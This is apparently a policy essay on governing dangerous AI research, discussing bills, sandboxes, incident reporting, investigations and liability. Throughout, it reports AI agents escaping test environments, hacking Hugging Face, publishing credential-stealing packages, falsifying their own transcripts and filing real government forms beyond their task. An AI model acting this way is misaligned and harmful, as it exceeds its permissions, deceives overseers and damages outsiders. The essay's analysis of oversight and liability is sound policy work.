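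Fines for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day, and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. The bill does not specify what would end an order, but Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and could make them stricter or looser.

Neither bill had advanced far by the autumn. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill as still in committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containment after the July break-in. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On November 19, three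 other members released an outline for a broader law, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will die, and its sponsors will have to start again.

Some advocates think the FRONTIER Act leaves too much to companies, because each developer would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Department of Commerce. In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. It also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits.

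*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) has a more detailed plan for taking the choice of thresholds away from developers. Within six months, federal agencies would create a common scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The scale would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. No company could rewrite the scale, which would deal with the problem that Anthropic's February decision exposed. But six months is very little time to agree on measurements that the companies have found inconclusive.

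### Can a law define recursive self-improvement?

A rule for models that help build their successors has to define what counts as helping. Lorica reasonably raises the case of a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Engineers have long used software to write better software, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so there is no obvious point where ordinary automation becomes recursive self-improvement.

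Lawmakers could try to define it by speed, in line with Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits, but this would be hard. METR gives two figures for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9 and 1.4, depending on which developers' models it counts. If the legal limit had been 1.5, the company would have broken it by the first figure but not by the second.

A definition based on permissions would be easier to apply. The law could cover any model that is allowed to change a successor's training code, data or rewards without a person approving each change. An inspector could check the permissions on the company's systems. A company might have an engineer approve hundreds of changes an hour without reading them, so the law would also need to define what counts as a real review.

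The law could also avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement." The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it in its definitions, but its duties on "internal use" would cover a model that writes training code. Congress could add a requirement to test any frontier model before it does substantial work on the next one, which is close to the proposal Lorica described. That requirement would probably cover nearly every leading model, since the companies all use their own models for programming.

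A broad definition does less harm in a testing requirement than in a ban. If a testing requirement covers a harmless coding assistant, the company loses some time and money on an unnecessary test. A ban with the same definition could stop most frontier development. Lorica's objection is therefore strong against prohibiting recursive self-improvement now, but fairly weak against checking internal models before they help build their successors.

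## Regulatory sandboxes and whether they suit research

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator eases or clarifies rules in return for closer supervision, whereas graduated rules add duties as research gets more dangerous. Governments designed sandboxes for new products that existing rules made hard to test, but much dangerous AI research has few rules to relax.

### From application to exit

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced its sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applications the following year. It wanted to help new firms reach the market and to learn about their technology. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea, mostly for finance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a guide to AI sandboxes, describes steps that most of them share. For a start-up with an automated investment app, they might look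 like this:

1. The start-up applies. It has to show that the app is ready to test and that the regulator would learn something from it.
2. The regulator chooses a small group, often four to twenty firms, and agrees a plan with each. The plan might limit the start-up to 200 customers who invest £500 each.
3. The regulator relaxes or explains the rules. The FCA could grant a restricted licence, waive one of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action over the test.
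4. The start-up runs the test, usually for between three months and two years, and reports to the regulator as it goes.
5. The test ends. The start-up is then supposed to follow the normal rules or withdraw the app, and the regulator often writes up the lessons.

Limiting the number of customers helps a great deal to keep the test safe. If the app lost all their money, the loss would be £100,000, which the start-up could set aside before the test began. The FCA agreed safeguards with each firm separately, and these could include compensation.

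Regulators can learn from a sandbox whether or not it waives rules. The French data protection authority, CNIL, only gives advice in its sandbox, because EU law does not let it suspend privacy rules. It worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for job seekers, then recommended standard prompts that ask people to enter as little personal data as possible. Utah's AI office, by contrast, can give a company up to two years of exemptions from state law, capped fines, or time to fix a violation. The office's first subject was mental health, and Utah then passed a law on mental health chatbots.

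### The EU's sandboxes

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which also delayed the high-risk rules, moved it to August 2, 2027. In April 2026, the Commission had still not adopted its detailed rules for running the sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

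artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* requires an authority to answer a sandbox application within three months and bars it from charging small firms, except for exceptional costs. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which can cover development and training as well as testing. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* lets the authority suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk. This gives regulators more control than they have over research that the Act exempts, but only over companies that volunteer.

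At the end of a sandbox project, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must publish at least a summary of their annual reports, which cover incidents and lessons.

A company in a sandbox that follows its plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. This protection may be of limited use, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a company supplies a system or puts it into service, which happens after the sandbox. It matters more for other laws, such as privacy law, which applies as soon as a company trains a model on personal data. If the privacy regulator helped supervise the project and gave guidance, the company cannot be fined under that law either. Article 59 of the AI Act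 separately lets some public-interest projects, in areas such as health and energy, reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

The company remains liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties. If a hospital's experimental triage system sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, the patient could still sue under ordinary liability law, even though the authority had approved the plan.

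Articles 60 and 61 also let a company test a high-risk system in the real world without joining a sandbox. The national authority must approve the test, but approval is usually automatic if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

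This last condition is one of the Act's few direct provisions on irreversible harm. The 2026 amendment added Article 60a, which lets countries permit similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, but without this condition. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a car's swerve, but it removes the safeguard where a mistake could be fatal.

Countries may also compete to offer lenient sandboxes. The Parliament's researchers warn that companies might choose the less strict ones. Article 58 makes this more tempting, because taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, a May 2026 article in The Regulatory Review, reports that critics doubt more broadly whether the schemes will be effective.

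The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. This could cover systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it is the sandbox closest to frontier AI. But the AI Office does not have to create it, and small and mid-sized firms would get priority.

### The American and British plans

| Scheme | Who would run it | Main benefit to companies | Progress |
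|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | National authorities, and possibly the AI Office | Guidance and protection from fines | Required by August 2, 2027 |
| US SANDBOX Act | White House science office, with federal agencies | Waivers of federal regulations | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Government, with existing regulators | Supervised use of products in live markets | Launch announced in June 2026, with wider powers planned |

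Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. The bill would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set up a programme in which AI developers could apply for relief from federal regulations to "test, experiment with, or temporarily offer" their products (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*).

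A company could renew its two-year waiver four times, for a total of ten years. In exchange, it would send regular safety reports, disclose the risks to consumers, open its records to the science office and report serious harm within 72 hours. The programme would end after 12 years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750* (2025).

Cruz told a hearing that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," as Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reported. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a means of broad federal deregulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the idea of a federal sandbox but shares part of this concern, warning that the waiver powers are largely uncapped and that a president could give favoured firms a decade of special treatment. The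 bill also provides no money, although someone would have to judge the applications and read the safety reports.

The bill went to committee the day Cruz introduced it and had moved no further by May 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists only one enacted federal AI law, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Like the other pending AI bills, the SANDBOX Act will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

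The British government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab between October 2025 and January 2026. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Lab as a sandbox for the whole economy that would let companies deploy "responsible AI products and services" under close supervision in live markets. In June the government announced the launch, with the Ministry of Justice leading the work in the legal sector. *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, a note by the law firm Howard Kennedy, explains that companies can test tools with regulators alongside them instead of interpreting overlapping rules on their own.

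Guidance of this kind needs little new law, but setting rules aside may need an Act of Parliament. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, made this point about the Lab in a March debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would expand sandbox powers (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*). It would let firms try out AI tools in controlled settings with some of the usual protections relaxed. Industry groups liked the proposals but wanted more clarity, and others worried about safety (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*).

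### What ten years of sandboxes have shown

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed the first decade of sandboxes and found fairly good evidence that they help the firms that take part. For instance, economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied British participants and concluded that the scheme helped young firms raise capital and spurred innovation. But they could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as a stamp of approval, in which case the scheme may partly have moved money to the chosen firms from their rivals.

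Allen found almost no evidence on whether sandboxes improve regulation or benefit the public. The FCA's 2017 review of its own sandbox mostly counted benefits to firms, such as faster launches and easier access to finance. Part of its evidence on consumer protection was that it had designed safeguards with the firms, which does not show how well those safeguards worked.

Cato cites a 2020 World Bank survey that partly fills this gap. Half of the agencies running sandboxes reported that they had revised regulations because of what they learned. The result is meaningful, but the agencies were assessing their own programmes, and a revised rule is not necessarily better.

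Allen also gives reasons why regulators may learn less than they hope. Only volunteers take part, so an agency learns nothing about companies that already comply or those that deny the law applies to them. An agency that has chosen a firm may become its "cheerleader" and be reluctant to share bad news about it with other agencies. Doug Sarro, who studied cryptocurrency sandboxes in Canada, similarly found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. They also kept using the special arrangements long after firms had nominally left.

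Sandboxes are also expensive to run. In a 2019 study for the United Nations, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. The study found that agencies could answer most of their questions without a live test. When an international network of financial regulators tried to run tests across borders, it received 38 applications. Nine passed the assessment, and two led to a live test.

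Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is out of date. She doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, and her examples include a 2024 model that could not count the letters in "strawberry". Models have improved enormously since then, but her criticism of sandboxes doesn't depend on AI being weak. If anything, the cheerleader problem gets worse when the technology is valuable, because the agency has more to lose by stopping a test.

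### Should participants be liable?

Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors make a much more favourable case, which The Regulatory Review summarised in 2023. They were responding to EU proposals for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its AI causes even if it took all reasonable care. They argue that this would amount to a ban on developing systems whose inner workings are hard to test.

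They propose keeping strict liability but adding a sandbox in which developers can test "without liability". Liability would begin after a system had passed its tests. Developers would then be more willing to try high-risk ideas with large benefits, and regulators would see problems early. Truby and his co-authors cite the sandbox run by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, where many participants reported high satisfaction, which is again evidence about benefits to firms. They acknowledge that their proposal draws heavily on finance and may need more research before it can work for AI generally.

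Suppose a test is worth €60,000 to a company and has a 2% chance of doing €5 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is €100,000. If the company had to pay for the damage, it would cancel the test or improve its safeguards until the chance fell below 1.2%. If it had immunity, it would run the test despite the 2% risk, and outsiders would bear any loss.

Truby's argument is stronger if the public also gains from the test. If the test produced safety knowledge worth €200,000 to other people, its total benefit would be €260,000, and liability would prevent a worthwhile experiment. But immunity is an unfair way to fix this, because it makes the victims bear the losses from producing knowledge that benefits everyone. A government could instead pay for part of the company's insurance, so that the test went ahead and anyone it harmed was still compensated.

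The EU's decision to keep participants liable therefore seems right for research that could harm strangers. Liability may deter some companies from joining, as critics have complained, but a company that declines because it couldn't pay for the likely damage probably shouldn't run the test.

### Do sandboxes suit AI research?

The hypothetical company would have little reason to join a sandbox. The AI Act's research exemption already covers its work while the model is under development, so an authority would have few rules to relax. The company might not even qualify, because the EU sandboxes are for providers and "prospective providers" of AI systems, before they supply a system or put it into service. This company never plans to supply one, and by June it had arguably put its system into service for its own staff.

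The SANDBOX Act would also do little for AI research. A firm that makes diagnostic software might want relief from a medical device rule, but few federal regulations stop anyone from training a model and using it to write code. The Senate committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, describes the sandbox as space to "test and launch" AI. Britain's Growth Lab is likewise meant for products in live markets.

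A voluntary sandbox is a poor way to find dangerous research. The companies that join might be careful ones seeking advice, since careless ones could avoid scrutiny by staying out. Financial firms accept supervision because they usually cannot operate without a licence. An AI laboratory that needs no permission gives up some freedom by joining and gets very little in return.

Legal supervision also does not by itself contain an experiment. OpenAI intended its July tests to stay in an isolated environment, and a sandbox plan would presumably have recorded that intention. The agents got out through weaknesses that whoever wrote the plan would not have known about. A customer limit makes a financial test safe, but there is no equivalent here, because an agent with an unnoticed route to the internet can reach any company online.

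The SANDBOX Act also allows 72 hours to report harm, which is reasonable for a faulty loan app but too slow for an escaped AI agent. OpenAI's monitors noticed the September escape within minutes, yet the kill switch still failed. An official who read about it three days later could have helped investigate the escape but not stop the agent.

Many authorities would also struggle to judge the plan. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework to help EU authorities assess AI systems technically, and describes such assessment as a serious challenge even for ordinary sandboxes. Judging whether a frontier model could escape from its test environment is harder, and OpenAI itself misjudged this.

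Sandboxes could still help with some kinds of research. The hypothetical company could ask an authority whether its daily use of the model counts as a "purely internal process" before relying on that exception. Outside researchers could benefit more, because testing another company's model for weaknesses may break its terms of use or hacking laws. In its January 2026 response to the Growth Lab consultation, BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, asked for "safe harbours" to protect researchers who test high-risk models in this way. Here a legal rule does stand in the way of useful research, and a regulator could relax it without making the experiment more dangerous.

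Singapore's schemes are also closer to what AI researchers need. One brings together model developers, outside testers and companies that use the models to agree on common tests. Another, announced in July 2025, covers AI agents and risks such as leaked data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. These schemes improve the tests without having to waive any law.

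### What dangerous research would need

Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 copies of its model with the safeguards off, to test whether the copies can break into a simulated power grid. A supervised scheme could keep the basic structure of a regulatory sandbox but would need to change almost every stage.

| Stage | Ordinary sandbox | Scheme for dangerous research |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Companies volunteer | Certain experiments must enter |
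| Before the test | Agree a plan | Agree a plan, then have outsiders attack the containment |
| During the test | Regular meetings and reports | Small steps, live monitoring and a tested way to stop |
| Harm to others | Ordinary liability, sometimes with agreed compensation | Insurance or money set aside in advance |
| Exit | Move to the normal rules | Secure or delete the model, and share the safety lessons |

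Entry to a sandbox could depend on the type of experiment, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. A list of types would miss some dangers, but it would not rely on careless companies to volunteer.

Containment needs to be tested in practice as well as described in writing. An outside team could attack the test environment before the first run, as OpenAI had its own models do during the autumn pause. The team could also trigger the kill switch in a rehearsal to check whether it works.

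The company could then begin with ten copies instead of 1,000, or with a weaker model, and continue only after an assessor had reviewed the results, as in an early drug trial. The monitors might catch simpler failures before they did much harm, but some danger would remain because a large group of agents may do things that a small one does not.

The supervisor should not also be responsible for the project's success. Under Article 57, EU authorities must use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". That instruction is sensible for an official helping a small firm with paperwork, but awkward for one deciding whether to shut down an experiment in which a company has invested $50 million. One group of staff could advise the company while another held the power to stop the test.

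**Exit** is different because the experiment may leave behind a model that is good at attacking power grids. A financial firm that finishes its test can start selling its product. After an experiment like this one, the authority would have to decide whether anyone still needs the model's weights, who may keep them, and how securely.

The lessons should also reach other developers, even if the details stay secret. OpenAI's July disclosure, for example, helped Anthropic find its own incidents. Under the EU's current rules, a company can keep its exit report from the public, so another laboratory might repeat its mistakes.

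All of this would be expensive, and many regulators have already found ordinary sandboxes harder to staff than they expected. The result would resemble American approval of dangerous pathogen experiments more than the FCA's scheme. The EU sandboxes' protection from fines would still be worth keeping. A company that followed the agreed plan and promptly reported a containment failure could be protected from fines but still liable to anyone it had harmed, so its staff would have less reason to hide the failure.

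## Reporting, investigation and liability when research goes wrong

A government can let experiments run and deal with the failures, instead of deciding beforehand which ones to allow. Developers would have to disclose what went wrong and pay for any harm. This follows Wildavsky's advice to allow trials and get better at recovering from errors, and it needs fewer officials than a licensing system. But it works only if the authorities hear about the failures, and it was doubtful whether the reporting laws in force in July 2026 covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

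### What companies must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must keep track of "serious incidents", document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health
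2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The definition suits a faulty medical device better than a model that escapes from a test. Even the clause on infrastructure is narrow. If agents blacked out a city and engineers restored the power the next day, the company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

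California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 define the term identically. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
3. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
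4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm |
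| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |

These deadlines have limited effect because a company has to recognise an incident before it can report it. If the reporting period had begun with OpenAI's security alert on July 19, a report would have been due by July 22 under New York's limit and by August 3 under California's. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before either deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the period of about eight weeks between the first signs of trouble and the alert.

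### Was the July break-in reportable?

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a LawAI commentary written days after OpenAI's disclosure, explains why reporting may not have been mandatory. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company, or they might just have used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The hardest requirement to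 meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the models had done so little damage.

LawAI notes that some of the agents were later found to have falsified their own transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that an incident often has to be investigated before a company can tell whether it meets the definition and must be reported.

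*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future lawmaking. But California interprets the law as not having required a report on one of the most informative AI incidents of its first year. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to provide only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

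OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the Act's literal wording required it to. Of the four outcomes, only serious harm to property was plausible, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines could still make the incident reportable, because they also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights, so the model can evidently be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission says it will enforce the Act in line with them.

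**The involvement of a released model** made it easier to establish a duty to report under the EU AI Act. The Act's model rules may not cover a model that was never put on the market, such as the prototype mainly responsible for the incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. A reportable incident need only result "directly or indirectly" from a model the Act covers. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, a proper report also had to describe the prototype.

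This was partly luck, because if the hypothetical company's unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, the company could have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

### Incidents that companies kept to themselves

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is part of the explanation. This seems plausible, since the RubyGems incident resembles the one OpenAI did report.

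Other incidents are strange but not very harmful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

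The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and put a Department of War official in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

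### Proposed repairs

LawAI's main recommendation for California is to make companies report events that anyone can observe, whether or not they cause harm. These would include a theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. Several other changes would support this one:

- **Near misses.** Companies would also report close calls, along with anything else they considered important to public safety.
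- **Unreleased models.** The duty would apply to the developer and cover all of its foundation models, including those in training. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's prototype was above SB 53's compute threshold.
- **Detection.** Companies would have to maintain reasonable procedures for noticing incidents, so that they gained nothing by not looking.
- **Warnings to others.** The state could send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. At present it may not share incident reports with them.

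For the EU, LawAI suggests extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in Europe, though it is unsure whether the Act's wording would allow this. It also suggests a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report.

One objection to incident reporting is the volume. A coding agent that ignores a read-only setting has circumvented a control, and a large company might see this many times a day. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could first report urgent cases in a simple notice and combine routine ones in periodic reports. The numbers seem manageable, since a confidential American scheme for pilots and other aviation staff handles roughly 100,000 reports a year. Regulators could also sort AI incidents by what the model accessed, so that an agent that got onto the internet would rank above one that overwrote a colleague's file.

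On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. The topics included a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent verifiers stationed inside the laboratories, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover loss of control.

Newsom published the results on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for expanded incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. These measures go well beyond disclosure, and a shutdown power would address the weakness of any system that relies only on reports made after harm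 has occurred.

None of this is law yet. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then. Britain is further behind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI rules.

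### Who gets to investigate

A company's report contains only what the company knows and chooses to include. Anyone checking the report needs access, and for now the developer decides how much to give. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the investigations of the recent incidents were voluntary and limited in scope, and that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

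METR says a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects this to take weeks or months, far longer than its own inquiry at OpenAI.

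Air accident inquiries show what investigators can do when they have legal powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) runs these inquiries independently of the agency that regulates airlines.

| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | An NTSB crash inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models' behaviour, by agreement with OpenAI | Whatever the NTSB considers relevant, including management decisions |
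| Access | Voluntary | Legal power to demand records and testimony |
| Time | Six days on site | Usually one to two years |
| Redactions | OpenAI removed some information that mattered to the conclusions | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on trade secrets and cockpit recordings |

When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an aircraft accident, the manufacturer's engineers take part because they know the aircraft best, but its lawyers are barred. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits over damages. An AI inquiry could work the same way, since outsiders would struggle to understand a company's training systems without help from its staff.

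AI incidents also pose problems for investigators that crashes do not. An AI system can falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Investigators may need to run the model that misbehaved, so the company would have to keep a dangerous model's weights and protect them from theft. LawAI's proposal that developers preserve evidence for five years would need an exception or special security for those weights.

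Even a good inquiry can finish too late to prevent another accident. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators published preliminary findings within a month. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, months before the final report on the first. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second. Investigators' findings are therefore not enough without someone who is able and willing to stop the activity.

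### Negligence and strict liability

An outsider harmed by a company's research may be able to sue. Under **negligence**, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under **strict liability**, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

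Suppose an experiment is worth $300,000 to a company but carries a 3% chance that its AI agents will escape and do $20 million of damage to strangers. For $200,000, the company can hire experts to attack the test environment first and fix the weaknesses they find, which reduces that chance to 1%.

The check prevents $400,000 of expected damage, so a reasonable company would pay for it. A company that skipped it would probably be negligent. If the company paid for the check and the agents escaped anyway, the victims would get nothing under negligence and $20 million under strict liability.

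The liability rule also affects whether the experiment happens. After paying for the check, the company would still gain $100,000, but strangers would face expected damage of $200,000. Under negligence, the company can ignore that remaining risk and go ahead, but under strict liability it would cancel because it would have to pay for the damage. Strict liability is better at protecting people who never agreed to the risk, although it may prevent experiments that mainly benefit people outside the company.

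Proving negligence also requires evidence that victims rarely have. Hugging Face could see its own servers but not OpenAI's test environment or the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed. Reporting duties and liability therefore work better together, because reports can supply the facts needed to establish liability.

Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products supplied after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. But they compensate only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim. They also probably would not cover a research prototype that nobody supplied.

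Criminal law has a different gap. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case and should test it. It also wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

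On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two types of claim the suit relies on. Both are much older and broader than SB 53, and neither depends on its definition of a critical safety incident.

The first is **unfair competition**. California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

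The second is **public nuisance**, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This claim comes closest to the central dispute about research because it would make OpenAI liable for the experiment itself, even though the company never sold the prototype.

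California says the attack was foreseeable. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The warning signs in May support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an official with subpoena power had trouble getting the facts.

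OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. These are good reasons to consider OpenAI more open than some of its rivals, but they are a weaker defence against the claim that its earlier precautions were inadequate, because an entire industry can take inadequate precautions.

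Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, repay money and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but they could be enormous if it counted every misled customer separately. An order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than the money, because a judge could in effect set containment standards that the legislature has not set.

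The case is only weeks old, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

### What liability cannot do

Damages can pay to rebuild a server, but they cannot reverse a death. For irreversible harm, liability is useful mainly if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful beforehand, and it gives no protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

**A company may be liable for more than it can pay.** Suppose a company with assets of $5 billion runs an experiment with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the danger completely.

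Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. American nuclear operators must insure each site for $500 million and share the cost of larger accidents, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. That would still cover only a small part of the damage in the example, and insurers would need a way to price the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company caused limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. The July break-in might be such a case. But a jury would have to estimate how bad it could have been, and experts disagree enormously about that.

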